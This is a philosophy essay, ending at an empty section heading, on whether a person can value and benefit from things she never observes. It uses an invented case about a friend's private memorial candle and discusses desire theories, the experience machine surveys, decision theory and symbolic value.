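# Valuing what nobody will observe: discovery, over-fitting and value drift in persons

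## What it means to value something nobody will observe

People often care about things they will never see. A grandmother may want her grandchildren to do well long after her death, and a man may light a candle in private for a friend who has died and never mention it. These attitudes raise two puzzles. The first is whether something can be good or bad for a person if she never experiences it. The second is how to understand a change in what a person cares about. When somebody begins in middle age to care about what nobody will see, she may have discovered something about herself, made a mistake about herself, or become a person with different concerns, and it is often unclear which. Work on these puzzles is scattered across the philosophy of well-being, decision theory, the theory of personal identity and the psychology of self-knowledge, and researchers in these fields do not always use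 the same words for the same things.

### Ana and the candle

An invented case combines the puzzles. Ana's brother died when she was 22. At 25 she cared about the kindnesses she could see: the friends who came to the funeral, the letters, the neighbour who brought soup. When someone said that other people must be thinking of her brother without telling her, Ana answered that it made no difference to her if she never heard about it. Her friend Ben had lit a candle at the funeral, and on every anniversary since, he has lit another at home, alone. He has told nobody about these candles and never will.

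At 45, Ana still cares about the kindnesses she can see. By her own account, she now also cares whether Ben lights a candle for her brother each year. She does not know whether he does. She remembers the candle at the funeral and hopes he has kept up the habit, but she does not want to hear about it. She says she would rather Ben lit the candle without her ever knowing than forgot the day while she wrongly believed he had lit it. Each spring she now also clears the leaves from the grave next to her brother's, which no relatives visit any more, and she tells no one.

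Ben did the same thing every year, and Ana knows as little about it at 45 as she did at 25, so whatever has changed is in Ana.

### Wanting a thing for itself

A person's values, as the term is used here, are the things she cares about for their own sake. Philosophers mostly discuss them as desires. According to the entry *Desire* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who desires something tends to act, feel and think in certain ways, and philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes the state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Ana fits this theory a little awkwardly, because she could do hardly anything about Ben's candle without spoiling its privacy. The encyclopedia discusses a similar difficulty, the desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless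 of what one does. Defenders can reply that such attitudes are only wishes, or that the disposition to act exists even though sensible people rarely act on it. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. This theory fits Ana better, because she would be glad if it seemed to her that Ben had lit the candle, and she can have that disposition even if nothing ever triggers it.

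Wanting a thing for itself differs from wanting it as a means. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a woman who wants it to snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so intuitively she has gained nothing. Elsewhere, Heathwood makes the same point with someone who wants to turn on a CD player only in order to hear the Pixies, and who is no better off if it comes on but plays no music. A person can also want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he would lose sleep if she did badly.

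The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "realizer" desires. Someone who wants to be civil may, for that reason, want to refrain from shouting at a drunk in the street. Refraining is an instance of civility rather than a means to it. Ana might want the candle in this way, if she ultimately cares that people remember her brother and a candle lit for him is one form of remembering. She would then get what she wants even if the candle had no further effect.

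To value something "for its own sake" is to want it as an end, which leaves open for whose sake one wants it. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, separates these two questions. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between a person, an object and a strength. Barrett adds a target, the one for whose sake the person has the desire, and writes the relation as D(A, x, s, t), which means that agent A desires that x obtain, with strength s, for the sake of target t. Wanting something for someone's sake need not mean wanting it as a means to something in that person's life. In Barrett's example, a friend's child is in danger, and you may want the child to be safe as an end, whether for the child's sake, the parent's sake or nobody's in particular. Ana's wish about the candle could likewise be for her brother's sake, Ben's, her own or no one's, so saying that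 she values the candle for its own sake does not imply that she wants it for hers.

### Getting what one wants and feeling satisfied

In ordinary speech, "satisfied" can describe a desire or a mood. Either can be satisfied without the other, so it is safer to speak of desire fulfilment when we mean the desire. On the standard account, which Heathwood gives, fulfilment requires only that the desired state of affairs occur, and the person need not know about it or feel anything. In *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, Lukas (2010) gives a satisfaction the form "S desires that p, and p", and a frustration the form "S desires that p, and not-p". Lukas wants people in the 29th century to flourish. If they will, he already has what he wants, although he has no idea whether he does.

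We must therefore distinguish whether Ben lights the candle from whether Ana believes that he does. Ana's desire is fulfilled if he lights it, even if she never suspects and feels nothing. If he stopped long ago, her desire is unfulfilled, even if she feels quietly certain every anniversary that he still lights it.

We can clarify what someone wants by asking which outcomes would count as getting it. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman called Nora wants tea, and what she wants depends on whether she would be satisfied by owning a cup of tea or only by drinking one, and whether she wants it soon or merely some day. Ana's preference can be tested in the same way. She says she would choose the candle without the belief over the belief without the candle. If we take her at her word, she wants something that Ben does, and not a state of her own mind, such as the quiet certainty one might think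 she really wants. Lukas similarly says that most people want to have a good reputation, and would not settle for the experiences that usually go with it.

None of this shows that Ana benefits when her desire is fulfilled without her knowing. The experience requirement is the claim that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience. Those who accept it deny that Ana benefits, and *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* also makes awareness of the fulfilment a condition of benefit. But what a person wants is separate from what benefits her, and the question of what Ana values concerns only what she wants.

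### Three ways of going unobserved

"Nobody will observe it" can mean several things, and arguments that are good for one of them may fail for another.

Ana's work on the neighbouring grave is a private gesture, an act done for its own sake or for its meaning that nobody but the doer will ever see. Ana still experiences it. She feels the cold, remembers having gone, and may walk home calmer than she came. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can therefore still explain why the gesture matters to her.

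Ben's candle is also a private gesture, but Ana values it and Ben is the one who sees it. For her it is an unobserved object in the strict sense, meaning a valued state of affairs that the person who values it will never learn about. Lukas's 29th century is another example, since many people will presumably observe how things go then, but he will not. In both cases the ignorance is a kind of accident. Ben could have let something slip, and Lukas remarks that a time traveller could go and look.

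With some facts no accident of that sort is possible. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes a photon sent out towards one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. By standard physics it should meet nothing on its way, and since it moves at the speed of light, nobody can catch up with it. *The Fabric of Real Things* has a spaceship that crosses the cosmological horizon, after which it may have no further effect on those it left behind. (Passengers would still see what went on aboard, so the photon is the purer example.)

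There may still be something definite to care about in such cases. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* warns against the general rule that what one cannot see does not exist. *The Fabric of Real Things* explains how we can still talk about the ship. An observer saw the shipyard, and the shipyard produced the ship, so her words can refer to the ship through these causal links even though no news comes back. If a statement about the ship can be true or false, then a desire about it can be fulfilled or frustrated. It is much less clear whether the desire is sensible, or whether its fulfilment could be good for anybody. Lukas himself lists the wish that the number of atoms in the universe be prime among the examples that critics find absurd.

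### When a new belief looks like a new value

Suppose that when Ana was 25, a neighbour had seen Ben through the window, lighting the candle, and had told her. She would probably have been touched, and might have thanked Ben and begun to think of the candle every year. At that age she cared about the kindnesses that reached her, and the neighbour's report would have made Ben's candle one of them. She might have looked to others as if she had started to care about private remembrance, but she would only have learned that Ben lights the candle, not started to care whether he does so unseen. At 45 she does care about that, even though she has not learned whether he lights it.

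Decision theorists mark this difference by separating derived from fundamental preferences. A derived preference rests on another preference and a belief about what serves it, while a fundamental preference does not rest on such a belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana at 25 gives a visit from Ben a value of 10 and the candle itself a value of 0. She thinks that lighting a candle would remind him of her, raising the chance that he visits on the anniversary from 0.3 to 0.5. Lighting it is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her and not lighting it 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she prefers that he light it. If she learns that Ben never goes out on that day, whether or not he lights a candle, both figures fall to zero and her preference disappears, though she still values a visit at 10 and the candle itself at 0. Suppose that at 45 she gives the candle itself a value of 4, a change that nothing she could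 learn about Ben's visits would explain. She will then prefer that he light it, by 4, even when she is certain that no visit will follow.

If every preference rested on another, the chain would either go on forever, which is too much for a finite mind to hold, or loop back on itself, in which case it would support nothing. So some preferences must be fundamental. Some philosophers doubt this because even a taste for chocolate would give way in strange enough circumstances. But a preference can change with circumstances without resting on another preference.

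A more difficult worry is that a clever enough theorist can always find a stable preference underneath an apparent change. Perhaps Ana wanted peace of mind all along and has only learned that thinking about Ben's candle brings it. This proposal can be checked, because a false belief about the candle would bring the same peace, and she says she would not accept the false belief in exchange for the candle. It is harder to dismiss the suggestion that she always wanted people to remember her brother and has come to see that lighting a candle in secret is a way of remembering him. The candle would then be the object of a realizer desire. She would have learned something about what counts as remembrance, and her fundamental preference would be the same as it was at 25.

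A new preference can also follow from learning something without being derived from what was learned. Suppose that Ana had learned something from her brother's old letters at 30 and had cared about unseen kindness from then on. The letters might have changed her in the way that grief or a long illness changes people, without giving her a premise from which she could infer that the candle served something she already wanted. Formal models of preference change differ in how much of this they can represent.

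### Rival descriptions of the change

*Discovery.* At 25, Ana already preferred that Ben light the candle, or that people remember her brother whether or not she could see them do it, but she did not know this about herself. She has since learned that she had this preference, and it has not changed.

In the over-fitting case, Ana has a self-model, a working theory of what she cares about, built from remembered choices, feelings and what others say of her. The model has come to fit accidents of that evidence, much as a curve drawn through every stray point on a graph will miss the next one. Ana believes she cares about the candle for itself, but she would turn out not to in a new situation where only the unseen act was at stake.

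In the *value drift* case, Ana's fundamental preferences have really changed, and she now cares about something she used to be indifferent to. At 25 she had no reason, by her own standards, to accept such a change.

Each description implies something different about Ana at 25. If discovery is the right one, she already had the preference then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire "standing" when a person has it but it is playing no role in her mind at the moment, and most of anyone's desires are like this most of the time. Some philosophers think that standing desires are merely dispositions to produce real ones. Even if we reject that view, we need to distinguish a standing desire from a mere capacity to acquire one, since almost anybody could come to care about almost anything after twenty years of the right experiences. It would help if the supposed preference explained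 something Ana did at the time. If she had flared up at 25 when a cousin said that nobody would think of her brother in ten years, a wish for him to be remembered would be a fair explanation, though a wish for him to be visibly remembered would explain it about as well.

The core claim of the online essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, as one commenter summarizes it, is that our brains treat "our values" as a thing in the world and learn about it as they learn about other things. The commenter finds this strange. A person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, finds out what they taste like, but the question of whether she liked them all along has no good answer. In the commenter's view, someone who turns away from what she used to value has changed her values without discovering anything about them. This seems right about the larvae, since nothing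 in the person's earlier life bears on whether she liked them. It is less convincing when someone's earlier life contains signs of her values that she misread.

Over-fitting is the right description only if Ana at 25 was more or less who she thought she was, someone who cared about the kindnesses she could see, and is still that person. That conflicts with part of Ana's story, including the choice she says she would make. Drift is the right description only if she lacked the preference at 25 and nothing else she cared about then, including her own ideas of how a person should change her mind, gave her a reason to acquire it.

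That last condition allows a fourth description, legitimate growth. Here too Ana lacked the preference at 25 and acquired it later, but her younger self had her own reasons to welcome the change. She may have disliked how much she needed other people to show her that they cared, and hoped to need it less. If so, she has become roughly the person she hoped to be, someone content for Ben to light his candle unseen. At 25 she said that unseen kindness made no difference to her, but we can't use that remark to choose between the four descriptions. She might have said it in any of the four cases, and nobody at the time offered her a choice in which only an unseen kindness was at stake.

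## Can something you never learn about matter to you?

Ana at 45 says she values Ben's candle, but this does not show that the candle is good for her. A soldier who dies shielding his comrades may care about their survival more than anything else, yet few of us would infer that their survival is good for him. The main reason to deny that the candle benefits Ana is the experience requirement.

### The case for the experience requirement

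As Bramble (2016) states the requirement in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like for her. She doesn't have to notice the effect or know its cause. If lighting the candle leaves Ben gentler for a week, and Ana enjoys his company more without knowing why, then lighting it has done her some good even on this view. The difficult case is a candle that doesn't affect her experience at all, and we will assume from here on that Ben's candle is like this.

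Many people find it obvious that something can be good or bad for you only if it affects your experience. Bramble says that an event that makes no difference to someone's experience does not seem to "touch" her, but he concedes that others say they lack this intuition. Defenders of the requirement also point out that cars and numbers cannot be well or badly off, presumably because they experience nothing. That is a good reason to think that only beings with experiences have a welfare, but it does not establish the further claim that everything good for such a being must show up in her experience.

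Bramble has an argument for people who lack the intuition:

1. If something could be good or bad for a person without affecting her experience, it could still be so after her death.
2. Nothing that happens after a person's death is good or bad for her.
3. So nothing is good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience.

Bramble defends the first premise by asking why a writer must be alive to benefit from fame if fame is good for her whether or not she hears of it. One might answer that death leaves nobody to benefit. Bramble replies that there is still the person who once existed, and that anyone who insists on a living subject must explain why being alive matters if experience does not. The experience requirement makes this easy to explain, since death ends experience.

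Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts much the same premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines that he is an exile who tried hard to bring up his children well and can never find out what becomes of them. Their lives go wrong, partly through his mistakes. If this is bad for him while he lives, Parfit argues, it is no less bad if it happens after he dies, because his death only ensures that he never knows. The two philosophers agree that either both unknown and posthumous events can be bad for a person or neither can, but they disagree about the second premise.

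Bramble supports that premise with artists such as Van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and Nick Drake, who lived lonely lives and died with their work almost unappreciated. Each wanted recognition and received an enormous amount after death. Bramble says that if posthumous success could benefit anyone, we would have to conclude that these lives were not so unfortunate, but we don't. He admits that the argument is not decisive, because posthumous benefits might be real but always slight, though he can think of no principled reason why they would be.

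The admission is more damaging than he allows. On Bramble's definition, to benefit someone is to make her better off in *some* respect in her life as a whole, and a life can be better in some respect and still be very unfortunate. A fairer test would hold the misery fixed by comparing Van Gogh with a second Van Gogh whose life was the same up to its last minute, but whose landlord burned all the canvases the next day. Anyone who thinks the second life went somewhat worse disagrees with Bramble, and can still say that both men were very unlucky. I suspect that readers will divide here much as they do over the original intuition, so the argument from death will mostly persuade people already inclined to agree.

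Bramble shows that we give up the experience requirement if we compromise by saying that Ana benefits only if Ben lights the candle *and* she is glad about it. Suppose she is glad, and one year Ben stops. Her gladness continues and nothing in her experience changes, but on this view she has lost a benefit.

### The machine and the deceived businessman

The best-known objection to the requirement comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in.

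Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, sets out the argument against "experientialism", her term for any theory on which only experiential states are good in themselves for a person. The most familiar version is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. The argument is that if some form of experientialism were true, most people who heard about the machine would want to plug in. Most do not want to, so no form of experientialism is true.

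The first premise assumes that people decide by asking what would be best for themselves, but they may have other reasons. Someone might refuse because she wants to help others, or because she doubts that any machine could be so reliable. Hawkins says she would refuse because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. She is inclined to think that such knowledge is good for her, but she is fairly sure she would want it even if it were not. We could set such motives aside if we knew which desires concern a person's own good, but knowing that requires a theory of well-being, which the argument was supposed to help us choose.

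So a refusal is better evidence about what people value than about what is good for them. The same is true of Ana's stated choice between the candle and the belief. A defender of the experience requirement can accept that she would choose the candle and still say that the candle would do her no good.

Hawkins collects several cases that don't involve the machine. In one, a woman is happy with a partner who is secretly unfaithful, and in another, a man's supposed friends despise him. In an example from Shelly Kagan, a man is deceived about his wife, his friends and his achievements. Philosophers usually describe him as a businessman who dies content. Most people feel that something has gone wrong in these lives, although the victims feel nothing wrong. Nobody in the stories chooses anything, so an irrelevant motive for choosing cannot explain the reaction.

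Roger Crisp suggested treating the machine in the same way, and Hawkins retells Crisp's version with twins. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is 100. Scientists put her sister Polly into the machine at birth, and Polly has exactly the same experiences as Molly at every moment. The question is whether Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, also recommends comparing experientially identical lives rather than asking who would plug in. He concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

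Even if we agree that Molly's life was better, it does not follow that Ben's candle is good for Ana. Hawkins points out that two different theories would explain the verdict about Molly. On the first, it matters whether certain states of affairs come about, so Polly's life went worse because she wanted to visit Japan and never did. On the second, knowledge matters. Polly was wrong about nearly everything in her life, which was bad for her whatever she wanted.

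On a desire theory, Ana's life is better if Ben lights the candle than if he does not, even though she never finds out either way. On a theory that values only knowledge, the two lives are equally good, because she knows no more in one than in the other. The deceived businessman and Polly hold false beliefs about the things they care about most, whereas Ana has no settled belief about the candle, only a hope. Someone can therefore consistently think that deception is bad for people and that an unseen candle does nothing for Ana.

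### What the surveys found

There had been at least one attempt to test Nozick's prediction by 2016, though Hawkins, writing that year, knew of no rigorous test. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original case to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality. Their reasons were not always the ones Nozick had in mind. His 1974 version lets people out every two years to choose new experiences, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9% of those who declined said, in effect, that coming out so often would be depressing.

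In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), De Brigard reversed the case by asking 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, to imagine that they had been living in the machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told one group nothing about the real life that awaited them, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Few of the "prisoners" wanted to leave, and only half of the "artists" did. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions risk aversion.

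Weijers then tried to remove the status quo. In his revised case, a stranger called Boris has already lived partly in the machine and partly outside it, and his experiences inside were much more enjoyable. Respondents say which life he should now choose. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% chose the machine for him.

| Survey | Case | Respondents | Preferred reality |
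|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Offer to plug in | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life unknown | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really a prisoner | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Choosing for Boris | about 80 | 45.5% |

We should not rely heavily on these figures, because the groups are small and differ in more than the wording they saw. Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's experiments for their small groups and for treating the loss of relationships differently from Nozick's case. His own survey used a more varied sample from two countries, but gave a fairly similar result. Weijers had also run an earlier version in 2011, in which respondents chose for Boris. When neither option was the status quo, 75 of 124 respondents chose the machine, against 45 of 93 when connecting would have been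 a change. That difference of 12 percentage points just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on the more lenient one-tailed test (p = 0.051).

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested less outlandish versions of the offer in a study published in 2017. They found that 29% of people were willing to use the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved how well they functioned. So part of people's resistance to the machine is to the tanks and electrodes. People were still much keener to function better than to have better experiences, although functioning better would presumably improve many of their experiences too.

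The status quo explanation considerably weakens the old argument. If people refuse the machine partly because they refuse most major changes, the size of Nozick's majority is weak evidence of how much they value reality. But this doesn't show that they place no value on it. In De Brigard's version the bias favours staying in the machine, yet about half of those who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave. Curiosity may explain some of those choices, but Hawkins' own example suggests that curiosity can be a way of caring about how things really are. And many of Weijers' respondents chose reality for Boris although the machine had given him far more enjoyment.

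Hawkins adds that the reversed cases test a different claim, that life in the machine is worse than some particular alternative, such as prison. A person may value reality and still stay in the machine to avoid prison. Status quo bias also has little influence on the comparison between Molly and Polly, since nobody there has to give anything up.

Ana's hypothetical choice also escapes the bias, because she doesn't know whether Ben lights the candle and so can't tell which option would leave things as they are. But there is another reason to be cautious about her answer. Weijers has asked people without philosophical training whether an event they never experience could make their lives go worse. They answered confidently, and often contradicted what they said about being insulted behind their backs. His evidence is informal, but it fits the common experience that people's answers about unseen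 things depend on the example.

### Which desires count

A desire theory easily explains why deception harms people who never discover it. On the simplest version, which Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil all her desires throughout her life. So if Ana wants the candle lit and Ben lights it, her life goes better.

Parfit rejects this version using an example in which he meets a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to be cured. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Philosophers often call this case "the stranger on the train", although Parfit's appendix on well-being mentions no train. The Unrestricted Theory implies that the cure is good for Parfit, which he finds implausible. Lukas defends an unrestricted theory against examples like this.

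Parfit has forgotten the stranger by the time of the cure, whereas Ana still cares about Ben's candle, and this difference may affect our reaction. In another of Parfit's cases, the desire also lasts. An exiled parent never stops wanting his children's lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge. Parfit says that on the theory he prefers to the unrestricted one, this is not bad for the parent.

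That theory, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. It does not require knowledge, so it implies that undetected deception is bad for someone who wants not to be deceived. Ana's desire about Ben's candle does not count, because it concerns something Ben does in his own kitchen for her brother. She could say instead that she wants to live the life of a woman whose brother people remember. Parfit rejects this reply by comparing it with a merely nominal change. When he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

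On the Success Theory, the exiled parent's failure is bad for him when his own mistakes ruined his children's lives, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Similarly, if Ana had spent twenty years trying to keep her brother's memory alive among his friends, Ben's candle would be part of her success, whether or not she heard of it. But she has done nothing to bring it about, so it isn't good for her on this theory.

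Mark Overvold proposed a stricter test at the start of the 1980s. Roughly, a desire bears on a person's good at a given time only if what she desires could not be the case at that time unless she existed then. Ben could light his candle even if Ana had died the year before, so the test excludes the candle. The test is clearer than Parfit's, but it seems too easy to pass by rewording the desire, since Ben's lighting the candle *while Ana is alive* does require her to exist. To exclude the reworded desire, we would have to add that the person must want the thing because of her own part in it, which Ana does not.

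James Griffin, who coined the phrase "experience requirement", offered a looser criterion in his 1986 book *Well-Being*: the desires that count are those whose objects enter or shape a person's life. This fits the case of the stranger fairly well, since a brief meeting shapes very little. It is harder to apply to Ana. Her brother's death has shaped her life more than almost anything else, and her wish that people remember him belongs to that part of her life, but whether Ben strikes the match shapes nothing in it.

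On the version Heathwood has defended, a person benefits when she desires something and simultaneously believes she has it. If Ana became convinced that Ben lights the candle, she would benefit even if she were wrong. His actually lighting it would add no benefit, and she gains nothing while she merely hopes that he does. This view comes close to restoring the experience requirement, although a belief need not feel like anything in particular.

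Barrett's idea that desires have a target suggests one more restriction, to desires that people hold for their own sake rather than someone else's. If Ana wants the candle lit for her brother's sake, lighting it is good for him, if it is good for anyone.

Most of these restrictions exclude the candle, and it is unclear whether Griffin's does, but all of them are consistent with Ana wanting it. Parfit's example works only because he wants the stranger to be cured, and philosophers would have had no reason to restrict desire theories if people valued only what was good for themselves.

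The candle could still be good for Ana on a third kind of theory that Parfit describes, the Objective List Theory, which holds that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. He suggests that the bad things include betrayal and slander, both of which can happen without the victim finding out. If a friend's secret betrayal is bad for someone, a friend's secret loyalty could surely be good for her. This seems to me the most promising way to argue that the candle benefits Ana, but it depends on seeing the candle as part of Ben's friendship with her, and he may light it only for her brother.

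### Values that are confined to experience

We can write the difference between these attitudes down. Let *s* be the state of the world and *o* what the agent observes, in the sense of how things seem to her, whether or not they are so. Her utility function *u*(*s*, *o*) gives a number to each combination, with higher numbers for combinations she prefers. Her values are confined to experience if *u* varies only with *o*, that is, if

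*u*(*s*, *o*) = *u*(*s*′, *o*) for all states *s* and *s*′ and every observation *o*.

If a person values only her own experience, she does not care which of two worlds is actual when both would seem the same to her. Her values reach beyond experience if there is at least one such pair of worlds where she does care.

In Ana's case, *s* says whether Ben lights the candle. Let *o* be either a quiet certainty that he does, which feels the same whether or not it is true, or no news at all. With invented numbers, three people might value the four combinations like this:

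| | Lit, she is certain | Lit, no news | Not lit, she is certain | Not lit, no news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about experience | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cares only about real kindnesses she is aware of | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana at 45 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The person in the middle row would mind being deceived by a false report, so her values are not confined to experience, but a candle she never hears about is worth nothing to her. Ana at 25 may have been like this, since she would probably have been upset to learn that someone had forged the letters of condolence. At 45 she ranks the second column above the third, 4 against 1, which matches the choice she says she would make.

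The table describes what people value. Describing what is good for them takes a separate function, say *w*(*s*, *o*). According to the experience requirement, *w* varies only with *o*. Bramble could therefore accept every number in Ana's row and still hold that, for a given *o*, her well-being is the same whether or not Ben lights the candle.

### Choosing without feedback

It may seem odd to have a preference about something when no evidence will ever arrive to say whether one got it. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which he published in 1965, shows why there is nothing incoherent about it. Jeffrey attaches utilities, or "desirabilities", to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the value the agent expects if it is true. Where we can list the complete possibilities *w* and their utilities, it is

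des(*A*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *A*) × *u*(*w*),

the average of the utilities, weighted by how probable each possibility is given *A*. Suppose that Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that she will become certain Ben lights the candle, whether or not he does. The proposition that he lights it then has a desirability of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1, and the proposition that he does not has 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

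Jeffrey's framework can start from the desirabilities of propositions, without a list of complete possibilities, provided that those desirabilities fit together. In particular, if *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*A* or *B*" must be the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. If Ana thinks it 60% likely that Ben lights the candle, "he does or he doesn't" has a desirability of 0.6 × 4.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.5. This suits people like Ana, who can compare a lit candle with an unlit one without settling every other fact about the world.

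These rules allow propositions that the agent could never check. For example, "Ben lights the candle and Ana never learns of it" has a desirability of 4 for Ana. Philosophers often explain desirability as the value of a piece of news, which is misleading here because Ana could not receive this news. If someone told her, it would stop being true. But the formula for desirability uses what to expect if the proposition *is* true, which doesn't require her to find out.

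A preference of this kind can also guide what Ana does. Suppose she and Ben work at the same clinic, where she draws up the rota, and Ben is due to work on the evening of the anniversary. She thinks there is a 40% chance that he will light the candle if he works and a 90% chance if he has the evening off. She could quietly take the shift herself, but the extra work counts as −1 for her. She doesn't expect to find out whether he lights the candle in either case. Taking the shift is worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 to her, and leaving the rota alone is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so she takes it. At 25, when an unseen candle was worth nothing to her, taking the shift would have been worth −1 and leaving the rota alone 0, so she would have gone home. She needs only her present estimate of what each option would bring about in order to choose.

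Ana may well get a warm feeling of having helped when she takes the shift, but she gets it because she believes she has made the candle more likely, and that belief would not please her unless she already cared about the candle. The feeling therefore doesn't show, as a sceptic may claim, that her preference is about her own experience. A sceptic may also object that Ana can respond only to her *idea* of the candle, since the candle itself never reaches her. The same is true of her beliefs about Ben, and we don't conclude that those are about her own mind.

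Coherence is a weak test, because even a wish that the number of atoms in the universe be prime would pass it. We therefore can't use the formal framework to judge whether Ana's preference is sensible, or whether the candle has the symbolic value that some philosophers find in gestures. Without feedback, Ana may also never discover that she is wrong about Ben. If he lights his candle before breakfast whatever shift he is working, she could cover his evening shift every year for the rest of her career without learning that it makes no difference.

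## What could be valuable about a private gesture?

Clearing leaves from a stranger's grave does the stranger no obvious good, and lighting a candle won't bring Ana's brother back. Nobody else sees either act, so neither can comfort a relative or set an example. Ana and Ben know this and don't expect anything to come of what they do. Philosophers have mostly tried to explain such acts by what the gesture means. Economists have more often looked for a benefit to the doer, such as a pleasant feeling or reassurance about her own character. If the economists' explanations are right, Ana is mistaken about what she values, since she thinks she cares about the grave and the candle.

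### Acts that stand for something

Robert Nozick introduced "symbolic utility" in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*. When an act stands for something a person values, she may give the act some of that thing's value, even though the act neither brings it about nor makes it more likely. According to *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book, Nozick thought that we act partly to express our commitments, including loyalty to friends. Ben can no longer do anything for Ana's brother, but if lighting a candle stands for loyalty to him, Ben can value it for that reason.

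Nozick wanted decision theorists to take account of this. As the online essay *Nozick's Dilemma* explains, he thought that a weighted sum of causal and evidential utilities leaves something out, and he added symbolic utility to the sum:

DV(*A*) = *w*c × CU(*A*) + *w*e × EU(*A*) + *w*s × SU(*A*).

DV(*A*) is the "decision value" of an act *A*. The act's causal utility, CU(*A*), depends on what it would bring about, its evidential utility, EU(*A*), on what it would be evidence for, and its symbolic utility, SU(*A*), on what it stands for. The weights *w* measure how much each kind of utility counts for the person choosing. Suppose clearing the grave gives Ana a sore back (CU = −1), is no evidence of anything she cares about (EU = 0) and stands for something she values (SU = 4). If *w*c is 1 and *w*s is 0.5, the decision value is −1 + 2 = 1, so she clears it. If *w*s were below 0.25, the decision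 value would be negative and she would stay at home.

The formula can describe what people value without showing whether they are right to value it. Nozick's examples include minimum-wage laws, which he thought some people support because the laws stand for helping the poor, whatever their effects.

Adams (1997), in *Symbolic Value*, makes the stronger claim that an act can be good because of what it symbolises. His example is Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who opposed Hitler. In June 1940, Bonhoeffer was sitting in a café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Nazi salute and whispered to Bethge to do the same, saying they would have to take risks for very different things. He later joined a conspiracy to kill Hitler, and the Nazis executed him for it. Adams would like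 the story of Bonhoeffer's life better without that salute, and he thinks most of us would admire a refusal, even one that changed nothing. He doesn't claim, though, that Bonhoeffer ought to have refused.

Adams's explanation is that a large part of being good is being *for* good things and *against* bad ones, and that symbolic acts are one way to be for or against something. Truthfulness can't be what we would admire in the gesture, since few of us mind the many lies that Bonhoeffer told as a conspirator. Symbolic acts matter most when we can do little else. Adams complains that most modern ethical theories have nothing to offer people who are helpless, although everyone is helpless at some time. When a friend is ill, most of us can do very little about her health, but we can send a card. It may cheer her up, but only because she is glad that we are for her. Similarly, Adams says, Jewish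 mourners can do nothing about the death, but they can still affirm what they are for by reciting the Kaddish, a prayer that hardly mentions death and mostly praises God.

Adams's argument doesn't need an audience, although these examples are mostly public and his main one, martyrdom, is a kind of testimony, which seems to need one. He thinks we can be for most things only because we have conventional symbols. A dog may like gentle people, but it can't be in favour of gentleness, because it has no way of representing gentleness in general. We can represent it with symbols, and Adams says we use our symbols to express our allegiance "to others or to ourselves". So Ben can be for Ana's brother while alone in a kitchen, by relying on the familiar meaning of a candle for the dead.

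Nozick and Adams would disagree about a man who lights a candle every year for a murderer he admires. Nozick would say the candle has symbolic utility for the man because it stands for something he values. Adams would say the man is "being for" something bad, and that his gesture is worse than doing nothing.

One might object that symbolic acts are self-indulgent, since Ana could spend the morning helping somebody who is alive. Adams partly agrees. If we have a realistic chance of doing real good, doing it usually shows more love than making a gesture, and a gesture that badly harms the cause it honours may lose its value. But he denies that we care about other people's lives only for their effects. We also care about one another as friends and allies, and we care what our friends value.

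### Acting out of grief

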